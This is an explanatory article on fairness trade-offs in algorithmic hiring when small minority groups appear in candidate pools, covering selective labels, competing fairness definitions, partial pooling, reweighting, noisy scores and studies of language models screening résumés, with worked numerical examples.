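# Fairness trade-offs in algorithmic hiring when candidate pools contain small minority groups

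## How a scoring model selects applicants and what makes a group small

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to find, assess and choose job applicants. Commonly, an employer scores every applicant with one statistical model and selects those with the highest scores. When a group defined by ethnicity, sex, disability or nationality is small, the employer may have very little evidence about how well its members do in the job, and the group's proportional share of the places may be less than one. Both problems have remedies, but most have drawbacks, such as somewhat lower quality among the people hired or the loss of a place for an applicant who would otherwise have had one.

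### From past hires to a list of scores

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into sourcing (building a pool of candidates), screening (narrowing it), interviewing and selection. Scoring models are used mainly in screening, which *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes as a candidate's first encounter with an algorithm. The simplest score is a keyword match between résumé and job, like the one recruiters use in *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment. Other tools score questionnaires, games and recorded video interviews, and *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) surveys them at length.

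To build a predictive model, the employer first collects records of past hires that pair each person's application with how they later did in the job. Someone must also decide what counts as doing well. When Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors in April 2019, eight built their assessments from data on the client's past and current employees, and vendors generally let the client choose the outcome, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay. The model can only be as fair as the outcome it predicts. Fabris and colleagues cite evidence that stereotypes can bias supervisors' evaluations against women and Black employees, and a model fitted to such evaluations will reproduce that bias.

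A fitting procedure then finds the weights on the application's features that best reproduce the recorded outcomes. The result is a function s(x) that estimates the expected performance of an applicant with features x. The employer scores each new applicant with this function and then either advances everyone above a fixed cut-off or uses a top-k rule, which advances the k highest scorers whatever their scores. Under a top-k rule, a place given to one applicant is lost to another, and the same is true for any employer with a fixed number of jobs or interview slots.

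Few applicants reach the interviews and offers that follow. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, analysed 88,666 applications for business and data analytics jobs at a Fortune 500 firm between 2016 and 2019. The firm received about 200 applications per opening and rejected 95% of them on the résumé. Ninety percent of its interviews led to no hire, which works out at roughly ten interviews and one hire per opening. Black and Hispanic applicants sent 13% of the applications but made up under 5% of the hires.

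### Only hired applicants show how they perform

An employer sees how well someone works only after hiring them, so its records don't show which rejected applicants would have done well. The literature calls this the selective labels problem, because the label, meaning the outcome that the model should predict, exists only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) points out that the employer therefore fits the model to the profiles of people it hired but uses it on everyone who applies, a much more varied group. University admissions have the same gap. In *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty*, Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis (2025) model the uncertainty in admissions and choose a policy that does well on average across it, rather than trying to recover the missing outcomes.

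More data of the same kind may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which the decision-maker accepts only people with one value of a single feature, and all of them succeed. Refitting on those successes pushes the model's weight on that feature to the top of its permitted range, because there are no records from anyone else to counter this.

The error can run in either direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a manager who sets a higher bar for African American applicants than for white ones. He hires fewer of them, but those he hires have good records because they had to clear the higher bar, so a model fitted to those records favours later African American applicants. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes the opposite case, in which a manager who feels threatened by very competent women hires only women who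 interviewed below average. The dataset omits interview results, so women with given qualifications look worse in the data than they are. Both managers leave few records of the group, so the small number of records alone doesn't show which way the error runs.

### Few applicants, few past hires

Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, 94 from a large group and 6 from a small one. The employer scores them all with a shared model, meaning a single model fitted to data on 2,000 past hires from both groups together. The second group is small in two senses that are easy to confuse. It has few applicants in the pool (6 of 100) and few past hires in the data (40 of 2,000, or 2%).

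When a group has few applicants, it may be impossible to select them at the same rate as everyone else, because places cannot be divided. If an employer has ten places for 100 applicants, the overall selection rate is 10%, and 10% of a six-person group is 0.6 of a place. If the employer gives the group no place, its selection rate is 0%, against 10.6% in the large group. If the employer gives it one place, the rates are 16.7% and 9.6%. No rate between 0% and 16.7% is possible for the small group, even with a better model or perfect knowledge of every applicant.

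A small group gets smaller at each stage of hiring, even if its members advance in proportion to their numbers. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), the average posting attracts 233 applicants, of whom about 36 pass screening, 7 pass the first interview and 2 receive offers. A group with 6% of those applicants would start with 14 people. Its proportional share would be two people after screening, 0.4 of a person after the first interview and about an eighth of an offer. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) reports on interviews with 40 people around a Danish recruitment agency. Two of them, a company representative and a job seeker, described a similar problem, saying that fairness is harder to achieve when the whole pool of qualified candidates is small.

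An employer can still hit the share on average, for example by drawing lots so that the small group gets one place in 60% of rounds and none in the rest. Over ten rounds, that comes to about six places for sixty applicants. In *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints*, Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh (2025) study requirements like this, which have to hold only on average, and prove that under a single such requirement the best search policy needs to randomise between at most two rules. The approach suits a firm that repeats the same search, as they say technology companies do when hiring software engineers. It is much less satisfying for an employer that hires once, since nobody can tell from one outcome whether the lottery was fair.

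Estimates for a group are less certain when the data contain few of its past hires. The uncertainty in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations (concentration bounds make this exact), so an average over 40 people is about seven times as uncertain as one over the other 1,960. The problem is harder to see in a shared model, which is fitted to minimise error over all 2,000 records. Because 98% of those records come from the large group, the overall fit hardly suffers if a feature has a different meaning in the small group. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from college admissions, where a test score may deserve less weight among wealthy applicants who hire tutors than among working-class applicants who do not. A separate model fitted only to the 40 records would not use the large group's weights, but its estimates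 would have all the noise of a sample of 40.

A group can be small in the current hiring round, in the firm's past records, or in both. A firm that already employs hundreds of women as engineers may hold a round in which only three women apply. Its estimates for women are fine, but it can't give them an exactly proportional share of the places. Another firm may recruit in a country for the first time and find that half of its 100 applicants come from there. It can easily give them five of ten places, but it has almost no basis for deciding which five people should get them. Measuring shares over several rounds would help the first firm but not the second. The second would benefit from borrowing other employers' records, though Raghavan and colleagues explain that pooled data reduce the noise of a small sample but pull the estimates away from the particular employer's needs.

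### Three definitions of fairness

Write S = 1 when the employer selects an applicant, Q = 1 when the applicant is qualified, and G for the applicant's group.

Demographic parity is the condition that all groups have the same selection rate:

P(S = 1 | G = small) = P(S = 1 | G = large).

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an alternative, compares only the qualified:

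P(S = 1 | Q = 1, G = small) = P(S = 1 | Q = 1, G = large).

Meritocratic fairness compares individual applicants rather than group rates. In Joseph and colleagues' version, an employer may give one applicant a better chance than another only if the first applicant's expected performance is actually higher. This must hold for every pair in every round, with high probability.

Meritocratic fairness, equal opportunity and demographic parity can require different hires even when everyone's merit is known. Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants are qualified, 18 from the large group and 2 from the small one, and the two from the small group rank 12th and 15th overall. If the employer wants the best ten, meritocratic fairness gives all ten places to the large group. Equal opportunity with ten qualified hires means taking half the qualified people in each group, so nine from the large group and one from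 the small. Demographic parity uses a lottery to give the small group an average of 0.6 of a place.

| Condition met | Places for the small group | Selection rate, small / large | Selection rate among the qualified, small / large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meritocratic fairness | 0 | 0% / 10.6% | 0% / 55.6% |
| Demographic parity, on average | 0.6 | 10% / 10% | 30% / 52.2% |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | 16.7% / 9.6% | 50% / 50% |

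Under equal opportunity, the employer hires the person ranked 12th and passes over those ranked 10th and 11th, which meritocratic fairness forbids. But the order of the rows depends on the example. If the two qualified members of the small group had ranked 3rd and 7th, the top ten would have included both, and meritocratic fairness would have given the group more places than either of the other conditions.

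Each definition also has a weakness that matters more when a group is small. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer can satisfy demographic parity by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as the percentages match. They add that this can happen naturally when there is little or no training data for one group, and a group with 40 past hires is close to that situation. Their own condition requires the employer to know who is qualified, but the employer never learns this about the applicants it rejects. They also set aside sampling error because, they argue, the relevant probabilities are easy to estimate when groups are reasonably balanced. That doesn't hold for a group of six applicants. If two of them are qualified, the only possible selection rates among the qualified are 0%, 50% and 100%.

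Meritocratic fairness seems the least controversial of the three, but it depends most on knowing applicants' merit. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) treats a score as evidence about merit, not as merit itself. On that view, an employer that follows the ranking may well be preferring weaker applicants to stronger ones without knowing it. In their follow-up paper, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), Joseph, Kearns and colleagues state that they assume an accurate mapping from an applicant's features to true quality and do not promise to correct for biased data. They also warn against allowing even a small fraction of unfair decisions, because those decisions could all fall on a correspondingly small group. In the running example, a tolerance of 6% would be enough to allow unfair decisions about every member of the small group.

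### What the employer has to trade

An employer that selects the 12th-ranked applicant instead of the 10th loses the difference in merit between them. That difference may be tiny, and if the ranking is wrong, the employer may gain merit instead. Li and colleagues point out that the belief that diversity must reduce quality assumes firms can predict quality perfectly, which they can't. When estimates for the small group are poor, so is any estimate of how much merit the employer would lose by selecting for parity.

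The harm to individuals is more definite. An applicant ranked 10th loses a job for the sake of a group's selection rate, and the six members of the small group may also lose out as individuals if the model fits other applicants better than it fits them.

Hiring a member of the small group also adds a 41st record to the existing 40, which improves later decisions about the group. Li and colleagues describe hiring as a balance between exploitation, which means choosing from groups with a proven track record, and exploration, which means choosing partly to learn about a group. An employer that explores accepts some risk to the quality of this year's hires in order to make better choices later.

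Exploration can also conflict with meritocratic fairness. An employer that knew everyone's merit could satisfy the fairness condition by hiring the best applicants. But while the evidence cannot yet show which of two applicants is better, the employer must give them equal chances, so it may not favour the less familiar one in order to learn. Joseph and colleagues calculated the resulting delay in a simplified setting, where a decision-maker chooses repeatedly among k options of unknown average quality. Without the fairness condition, it can guarantee better-than-trivial results after a number of rounds proportional to k. With the condition, the number grows as k³, and they proved that no fair method can do better. For ten options, ignoring constants, the number of rounds rises from about 10 to about 1,000.

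## Estimating merit for a group with few past hires

An employer with records on 2,000 past hires, 40 of them from a small group, has to decide how much the other 1,960 should influence its estimates for that group. They almost entirely determine the estimates in a shared model, but have no influence in a group-specific model fitted only to the 40. Partial pooling is a compromise in which the employer starts from the group's own records and pulls the estimate towards the estimate for everyone, more strongly the fewer records the group has. The best choice depends on how much the groups differ, which the employer can judge only roughly from 40 records.

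### Why a shared model fits the large group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the average error that a shared model minimises as a sum over groups, with each group's error multiplied by its share. For the 2,000 past hires this gives

average error = 0.98 × (error in the large group) + 0.02 × (error in the small group).

If the model predicts equally well for everyone, the small group contributes 2% of the total error. The fitting procedure will therefore increase error in the small group by one unit per person if doing so reduces error in the large group by just over 0.02 units per person.

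Suppose each applicant has two scores, T from a timed test and W from a work sample. The scores are uncorrelated, and in each group both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Given both scores, expected performance is 0.5T in the large group and 0.5W in the small group, perhaps because the small group's members take the test in a second language and their results mostly reflect language skill. Performance also varies for reasons that neither score captures, with a standard deviation of 1.

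The shared model averages the two groups' weights in proportion to their records, so the test gets a weight of 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 and the work sample gets 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. A member of the small group with T = 0 and W = 2 has an expected performance of 1.0, in the top 3% of the pool, but the model scores them at 0.02, near the middle. Another member with T = 2 and W = 0 gets 0.98, although their expected performance is 0. This poor fit raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.48 in the small group, but only from 1 to 1.01 over all 2,000 records.

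In this example, the employer selects about the right number of people from the small group but the wrong ones. If the group averaged one standard deviation lower on the test but performed just as well in the job, the shared model would score a typical member nearly half a unit too low, and the employer would also select too few people from the group.

Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, cite 2022 research which found that features rarely mean different things in different groups in personnel selection, and that when they do, the shared prediction tends to be too high for minority applicants. So an employer shouldn't assume that its shared model underrates a small group. But the finding is less reassuring for a group with 40 records, because even a large difference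 could go unnoticed.

An obvious check is to compare a group's average score with its average performance. *Learning from Outcomes* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this check as evidence-consistency. A ranking passes if some scoring function produces it and also matches the average outcome, within a set tolerance, in every group on a list. The shared model above would pass, because scores and performance both average 0 in each group. The paper shows that even a badly wrong ranking can pass. Suppose each member of one group has an 80% chance of success and everyone else has a 50% chance. A scoring function that gives the first group 0.8 and each of the others 0 or 1 at random gets both averages right, but it ranks half of the others above the group that should come first. The paper's stronger version therefore also compares scores with outcomes within each band of the ranking.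 In principle that would expose the shared model, but the top tenth of 40 past hires is only four people, too few for a reliable comparison.

### What a separate model costs

The noise that comes with only 40 records is easiest to calculate for the simplest thing an employer might estimate, the share of a group's hires who succeed. Hoeffding's inequality is a concentration bound, meaning a limit on how far an estimate is likely to lie from the truth. It covers the average of n independent outcomes that all lie between 0 and 1. The probability that this average misses the true one by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for t gives the half-width of an interval that contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ:

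t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the confidence interval's half-width is about 0.21 for 40 past hires and 0.03 for 1,960. If 70% of the hires in each group succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from 49% to 91% in the small group but only from 67% to 73% in the large one. To estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points, the employer would need 185 past hires from the group.

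The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives the same half-width, t, for the whole distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of hires below a score is within t of the true share for every score at once. An applicant who outscores 80% of the 40 past hires might therefore stand anywhere from the 59th percentile of the group to the top.

Both bounds hold for any distribution, so they are conservative. The usual normal approximation would put the small group's success rate within 14 percentage points of 70%, rather than 21. But both bounds assume that the 40 people are a random draw from the population the employer wants to judge. Past hires are not a random draw because someone selected them, and no concentration bound corrects for that.

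A scoring model has to estimate a weight for every feature, and each estimate adds error. With d uncorrelated, normally distributed features, a least-squares fit to n records adds roughly d/(n − d − 1) to the squared error on new applicants, in the units of the example. For 40 records, that is 0.05 with two features, 0.34 with ten and 1.05 with twenty. The shared model's misfit added 0.48, so a separate model would be better with two or ten features and much worse with twenty. If the groups' true weights differed by half as much, the misfit would add only 0.12, and the shared model would be better with ten features too.

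The only direct comparison here between separate and shared models comes from outside hiring. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) predicted incomes, deaths in intensive care and book ratings. In preliminary tests, fitting a separate classifier for each group raised error rates for both groups, because neither classifier could learn from the other group's data. In hiring, a separate model also makes a group's future chances depend on its few early records, which is dangerous when the employer hires repeatedly.

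An employer can also share the weights across groups and let only the intercept, a constant added to every score in a group, differ. Rolf and colleagues calculate that the group-specific part of the added prediction error is then 1/n of the error variance, or 2.5% for 40 records. A separate intercept would correct a model that scores the whole group too low, but it would not help the applicant with the excellent work sample, whose problem is the weights. Even this adjustment can backfire. In some of Rolf and colleagues' experiments, very small groups fared worse when the model had access to group membership, probably because it had so few records from which to learn how membership affects the prediction.

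### Partial pooling

Partial pooling uses the group's own data only as far as they can be trusted. In the standard version, which Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, sets out, each group has its own true average, and these averages vary around a common centre with a standard deviation that this section will call τ. Individuals vary around their group's average with a standard deviation σ. The estimate for a group with n past hires is

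w × (the group's own average) + (1 − w) × (the common centre), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here τ² measures how much groups really differ, and σ²/n measures the noise in the group's own average. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.2, the weight on a group's own data is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.025), or about 0.62, for a group with 40 past hires. The weight is about 0.99 for a group with 1,960, so pooling barely changes the large group's estimate. The simpler methods are extreme cases (*Income, education, and other poverty-related variables*, 2023). When τ approaches 0, every group gets the common estimate, and when τ grows without limit, each group's estimate depends only on its own data.

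An employer can apply the formula to the errors of its shared model. Suppose the group's 40 past hires performed 0.3 units better, on average, than the shared model predicted, while its predictions for everyone else were right on average. If the employer relied on those 40 records alone, it would add 0.3 to the score of every applicant from the group. With partial pooling towards zero, it adds 0.62 × 0.3, or about 0.18.

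If τ really is 0.2, the average squared error of the correction is 0.040 when it is set to zero, 0.025 when it is set to the group's own average, and 0.015 with partial pooling. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) explains that pooling improves predictions for new people but fits the existing records slightly worse.

Those gains are averages over many groups, and a particular group may lose. If the small group's true advantage is 0.5, the pooled correction will average about 0.31, so the employer will tend to underrate every member by 0.19. For any true advantage above about 0.32, the group's own average would be more accurate, despite its noise. A group equally far below average will tend to be overrated by the same amount.

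The choice of centre also matters, because the average over all past hires is almost exactly the large group's average. In the engineering study *On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions* (2023), one blade had plenty of data and three had little, and the estimated common average depended largely on the first. The full hierarchical model reduces the large group's influence by weighting each group's average by 1/(τ² + σ²/n) rather than by its number of hires. In the running example, this raises the small group's weight in the centre from 2% to 38% and the correction from 0.18 to 0.23. An employer with good records on the same group from other offices might do better still by pooling towards that group's average in those records.

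### Choosing the amount of pooling with only two groups

The formula needs a value for τ, but two groups provide only one gap to estimate it from. The simplest method takes the squared gap between the two averages, subtracts the part expected from noise and attributes the rest to true differences. With 40 and 1,960 past hires, the part expected from noise is 0.0255. Whenever the observed gap is below 0.16, the method therefore estimates τ as zero, which means using the shared model unchanged. If τ is really 0.2, this will happen about 38% of the time.

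*The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes the same collapse to zero when researchers combine only a few studies. *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models* (Chung, Gelman and colleagues, 2015) reports it for models in which the feature weights vary by group. The example with the test and the work sample would need such a model, which has even more spreads to estimate.

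A different standard method leads to the opposite extreme. Gelman shows that if the analyst starts by treating all values of τ as equally plausible and has only one or two groups, the calculation gives an infinite τ and does no pooling. He finds this reasonable in a sense, since data from one or two groups can hardly settle how much to pool. But it means that one standard method can lead the employer to ignore the 40 records and another to rely on them entirely.

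The choice has large consequences for the small group and almost none for the large one:

| Assumed τ | Weight on own data, 40 past hires | Weight on own data, 1,960 past hires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The employer therefore needs outside information. *The Quantification of Replicability* suggests either asking people who know the field how large a difference could plausibly be or looking at the differences found in earlier analyses. An employer might ask its recruiters how far a group's average performance could depart from the model's predictions. If they would be surprised by more than 0.4 units, a τ of about 0.2 is sensible, because roughly 95% of groups would then fall within 0.4 units of the prediction. A firm with many small groups, or with the same groups in many kinds of job, can also estimate τ from all of them together.

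*Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) likewise recommends using outside information when groups are few, and routinely checking how much the results depend on it. For hiring, the natural check is to rerun the selection with τ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If the same ten people are selected each time, the uncertainty about τ doesn't matter in that round. Otherwise, the selection depends partly on the employer's judgement, because its data aren't enough to decide it.

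### Reweighting and worst-group training

An employer can also keep a single model and change what it minimises. Importance weighting multiplies each record's error by its group's share of the population of interest divided by the group's share of the training data. The small group makes up 6% of applicants and 2% of past hires, so each of its records gets a weight of 3. Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the highest group error instead of the overall average.

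Applied to the test and the work sample, and leaving sampling noise aside, the methods give these results:

| Training method | Weight on test / work sample | Error, large group | Error, small group | Error, all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shared model | 0.49 / 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Importance weighting | 0.47 / 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Worst-group training | 0.25 / 0.25 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

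Neither importance weighting nor worst-group training adds information about the small group. Importance weighting barely helps, because tripling the group's weight raises its share of the total only from 2% to about 6%. Worst-group training removes three quarters of the small group's misfit but makes the model clearly worse for the other 98%. It also makes the result depend heavily on a few people, because giving the groups equal weight means that 40 records count as much as the other 1,960 combined. For estimating an average, 2,000 records weighted this way are only as precise as about 157 equally weighted ones.

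Rolf and colleagues tested importance weighting and worst-group training on five datasets, none of them about hiring. The datasets covered photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and census incomes. They tried worst-group training only on the two image tasks, where it reduced group errors more than importance weighting did. On the other tasks, importance weighting had little effect on predictions of course completion and income, and it made predictions of book ratings worse. Both methods helped most when a group had almost no training data, but a better mix of data helped more than either method.

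Hickman and colleagues tested a related method on data from 2,501 applicants to one US service firm. They trained 9,702 models to predict, from interview transcripts and questionnaire answers, whom the firm had screened in. Before training, they duplicated the records of successful Black and Hispanic applicants, or generated similar artificial ones, until the groups' pass rates had the ratio they wanted. They changed the training data because giving the model an applicant's group at the point of selection is probably illegal in the United States.

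The impact ratio here is a group's selection rate divided by that of White applicants. For the most accurate type of model, equalising the pass rates in the training data raised this ratio from 0.715 to 0.747 for Black applicants and from 0.611 to 0.649 for Hispanic applicants. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. Also making the groups equal in size typically added only about 0.01 to the ratios. The study is the closest to hiring practice, but its models predicted the firm's screening decisions, not job performance, and neither group was small. Black applicants made up 28% of the sample and Hispanic applicants 19%.

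### When more records help

Only new information can reduce both the misfit and the noise. Rolf and colleagues worked out how an employer should divide a fixed number of records between groups. They assume that a group's error falls as a power of its own number of records, n^(−p), and that the groups are otherwise alike. Average error is then lowest when each group's share of the records is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 1, a group that makes up 6% of applicants should supply about 20% of the records, or 400 out of 2,000 instead of 40. This holds even if the employer cares only about average accuracy, because the 41st record from the small group lowers average error much more than the 1,961st from the large one.

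The principle is more reliable than any exact number. In a trial with book reviews, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 2,500 records per group to estimate the best mix of groups for a larger dataset. These mixes lowered the worse-off group's error on average without raising the overall error. But over ten repetitions with a planned dataset of 40,000, the recommended share for one group ranged from almost zero to 82%, so an employer with 40 records cannot estimate its own curve.

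Collecting more records can't close every gap in error between groups. Chen and colleagues split each group's error into bias, variance and noise. Bias is the error left when the type of model is too rigid to fit the group, as with one set of weights for both groups, and a more flexible model reduces it. Variance comes from having a small sample, so more records reduce it. Noise is the part that no model could predict from the available features. Only new features can reduce it, such as a work sample in a firm that had relied on tests alone. If noise differs between groups, a model without new information can equalise their errors only by predicting less accurately than it could for at least one group.

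Chen and colleagues used census data to predict which of 32,561 people earned over $50,000. Their model missed 45% of the women who did and 39% of the men. As they increased the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap between women and men shrank by 40%, but they estimated that about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Much of the problem was among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, which suggests that the recorded features explained managers' pay better for men. Small groups do not always have higher error, however. In their hospital data, Hispanic patients were 3.4% of the sample and had the lowest error of five ethnic groups.

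In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked when a group benefits from more of its own data. They trained models on chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and handwritten digits, and for each grouping they varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. Some groups gained nothing, such as older patients, for whom the X-ray model was equally accurate whether it trained only on them or on none of them. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source.

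A group's size in the original training data didn't reliably predict the benefit. The best predictor was how far apart the groups lay in the model's internal representation when people with the same outcome were compared. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by type of image raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

None of this evidence comes from hiring, but the same reasoning applies to the test and the work sample. If good performers in the small group score differently from good performers in the large one, the employer needs more records from the small group. If their scores are similar, more records from either group will help about as much. The employer could measure the difference in its own data, but an employer with few records is liable to overestimate it. Alloula and colleagues give the same warning about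 a group of 60 images.

### Language models that screen résumés

A firm can ask a general-purpose language model to score résumés instead of fitting its own model to past hires. The scores then don't depend on the 40 records, but the firm still needs those records to check whether the scores predict performance in the small group.

It is unclear how accurately LLMs judge merit from résumés. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built résumés with a known order of merit and found that many models could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose. They also selected demographic groups at different rates, sometimes favouring historically marginalised ones.

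*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found a similar pattern in 1,416,000 choices between pairs of candidates by 20 models trained to follow instructions. Other things equal, the models favoured women and Black candidates and disfavoured disabled ones. The coefficient for disability was −0.072, about twice the −0.035 in base models, which lack that training. The coefficients for education, experience and grades grew by a larger factor, so disability counted for less relative to qualifications.

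Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, found much smaller effects of gender, ethnicity and origin, but did not test disability. They took 572 résumés from 11 occupations, added a name or a stated attribute, and had four models score each version from 0 to 100. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and two decision models, JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. The largest difference between groups in JEV's average scores was 0.37 points. The GPT models showed no statistically significant differences, but their scores were much less stable.

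When Ul Haq and colleagues reran the GPT models on identical résumés, an average of 18% of the top five candidates dropped out of the shortlist with Sol and 30% with Luna. The figure was 3% for JEV, and Laya gave the same answer every time. Adding a group cue changed the GPT shortlists about as much as rerunning the model did, so the variation between runs could easily mask an effect of the cue. Averaging several runs would reduce that variation.

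Tests that change the name on a résumé show whether a model treats identical qualifications alike. They would not reveal the kind of misfit the shared model had. A model that put nearly all its weight on the timed test would pass, but it would still overlook the members of the small group with the best work samples.

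## How unreliable scores raise or lower a group's selection rate

Scores tend to be noisier for a group with few past hires. This noise can raise or lower the group's selection rate, depending on whether the employer corrects scores for their reliability and on what share of applicants it selects.

### Raw and reliability-adjusted scores

Suppose true merit is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each applicant's raw score is their true merit plus random noise. The noise has a variance of 0.25 in the large group and 1 in the small one, so raw scores have a standard deviation of 1.12 in the large group and 1.41 in the small one.

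A raw-score cut-off of 1.43 admits 10% of the large group. This cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the large group's mean but only 1.01 above the small group's, so 15.5% of the small group clears it. Ordinary applicants far outnumber excellent ones, so noise moves more people above a high cut-off than below it. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, lists this over-admission of groups with noisier scores among the direct results of a simple model of a noisy evaluator.

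An employer that knows how noisy the scores are can replace each raw score with the applicant's expected merit:

expected merit = group average + r × (raw score − group average), where r = (variance of true merit) / (variance of true merit + variance of noise).

The factor r is the score's reliability, here 0.8 in the large group and 0.5 in the small one. This is the same arithmetic as partial pooling, except that it pulls a person's score towards the group's average rather than a group's average towards everyone's. A raw score of 2 becomes 1.6 for a member of the large group and 1.0 for a member of the small one. To admit 10% of the large group, the employer must now set the cutoff at an expected merit of 1.15. A member of the small group needs a raw score of 2.29 to reach it, and only 5.3% of that group score that high.

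*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) gives the general formula for this kind of employer. If the bar on expected merit is c and the noise variance is V, the selection rate is 1 − Φ(c√(1 + V)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When the bar is above the average, more noise lowers the rate.

Both effects reverse when the employer selects most applicants, as it might with a first filter that removes only the weakest. Noise in the raw scores then pushes more members of the small group below the low cutoff, while adjusting the scores pulls them up towards the average and above the cutoff.

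| Share of the large group selected | Share of the small group, raw scores | Share of the small group, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 94.7% |

### What a shared model does

Under a top-k rule, a shared model fitted to predict merit selects the same people as raw scores do. Suppose the employer regresses the merit of its 2,000 past hires on their raw scores. The fitted slope is about 0.79, which is almost exactly right for the large group but much too steep for the small one. The model multiplies everyone's score by this same slope, which leaves their order unchanged.

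To adjust properly, the employer needs a separate slope for the small group, but 40 records are too few to estimate it precisely. Even if the records were a random sample and the employer had observed each person's true merit, the estimated slope could easily fall anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65. With the bar at 1.15, the employer would select about 1% of the small group using a slope of 0.35 and about 11% using a slope of 0.65. An employer can therefore adjust in good faith and still select the group at a rate far above or below the correct one.

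The calculations also treat each applicant's noise as independent of everyone else's, but errors that come from having few past hires are partly shared. If the model's constant for the small group is too low, it lowers the scores of all six applicants, and they may all be rejected.

### Demographic parity and the quality of hires

In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) worked out how requiring an employer to select both groups at the same rate affects the quality of selection when scores are noisier for one group. In their model, each score equals true merit, minus a possible group-specific bias, plus noise with a group-specific variance. One employer ranks everyone by raw score and ignores groups. The other is Bayesian and uses each group's average, bias and noise variance to rank applicants by expected merit.

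When merit has the same normal distribution in both groups and there is no bias, demographic parity raises the average merit of the people selected by raw score but lowers the average merit of those selected by a Bayesian employer. If the overall selection rate is exactly one half, parity changes nothing in either case.

The two results are consistent because parity lies between the two employers' choices. Under raw scores, the last person admitted from the large group has an expected merit of 1.15, and the last from the small group has 0.72. Moving places to the large group therefore raises quality, and parity moves some of them. At parity, the last person admitted from the small group has an expected merit of 0.91, which is still below 1.15. The employer would gain by moving more places until the two figures were equal, at a selection rate of about 5% for the small group. Emelianov and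 colleagues prove that quality has a single peak at that point.

For 100 applicants, 6 of them from the small group, and 10 places, the three rules give these averages:

| Rule | Places for the small group | Total merit of the ten hires |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.91 | 15.39 |
| Demographic parity | 0.60 | 15.50 |
| Adjusted scores | 0.33 | 15.53 |

The figures come from formulas for very large pools, but Emelianov and colleagues found in simulations that such formulas predict average results well even with 50 applicants.

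The choice of rule barely affects the employer. Switching from raw to adjusted scores improves the ten hires by less than 1% in total, while the small group loses nearly two thirds of its places. Parity gives the employer about three quarters of that improvement.

The paper also limits how much a Bayesian employer can lose through parity. With selection rates up to one half, and if average merit isn't negative, the ratio of its quality to the quality under parity is at most

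1 + p(ν − 1) / (p + (1 − p)ν),

where p is the noisier group's share of applicants and ν is the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations of raw scores. In the example, p is 0.06 and ν is 1.26, so the Bayesian employer's advantage is at most 1.3%. The actual figure is 0.2%. Even if the small group's scores were almost pure noise, the advantage could not exceed 6.4%. A small group has few places to give or take, so a mistake about the whole group is cheap for the employer.

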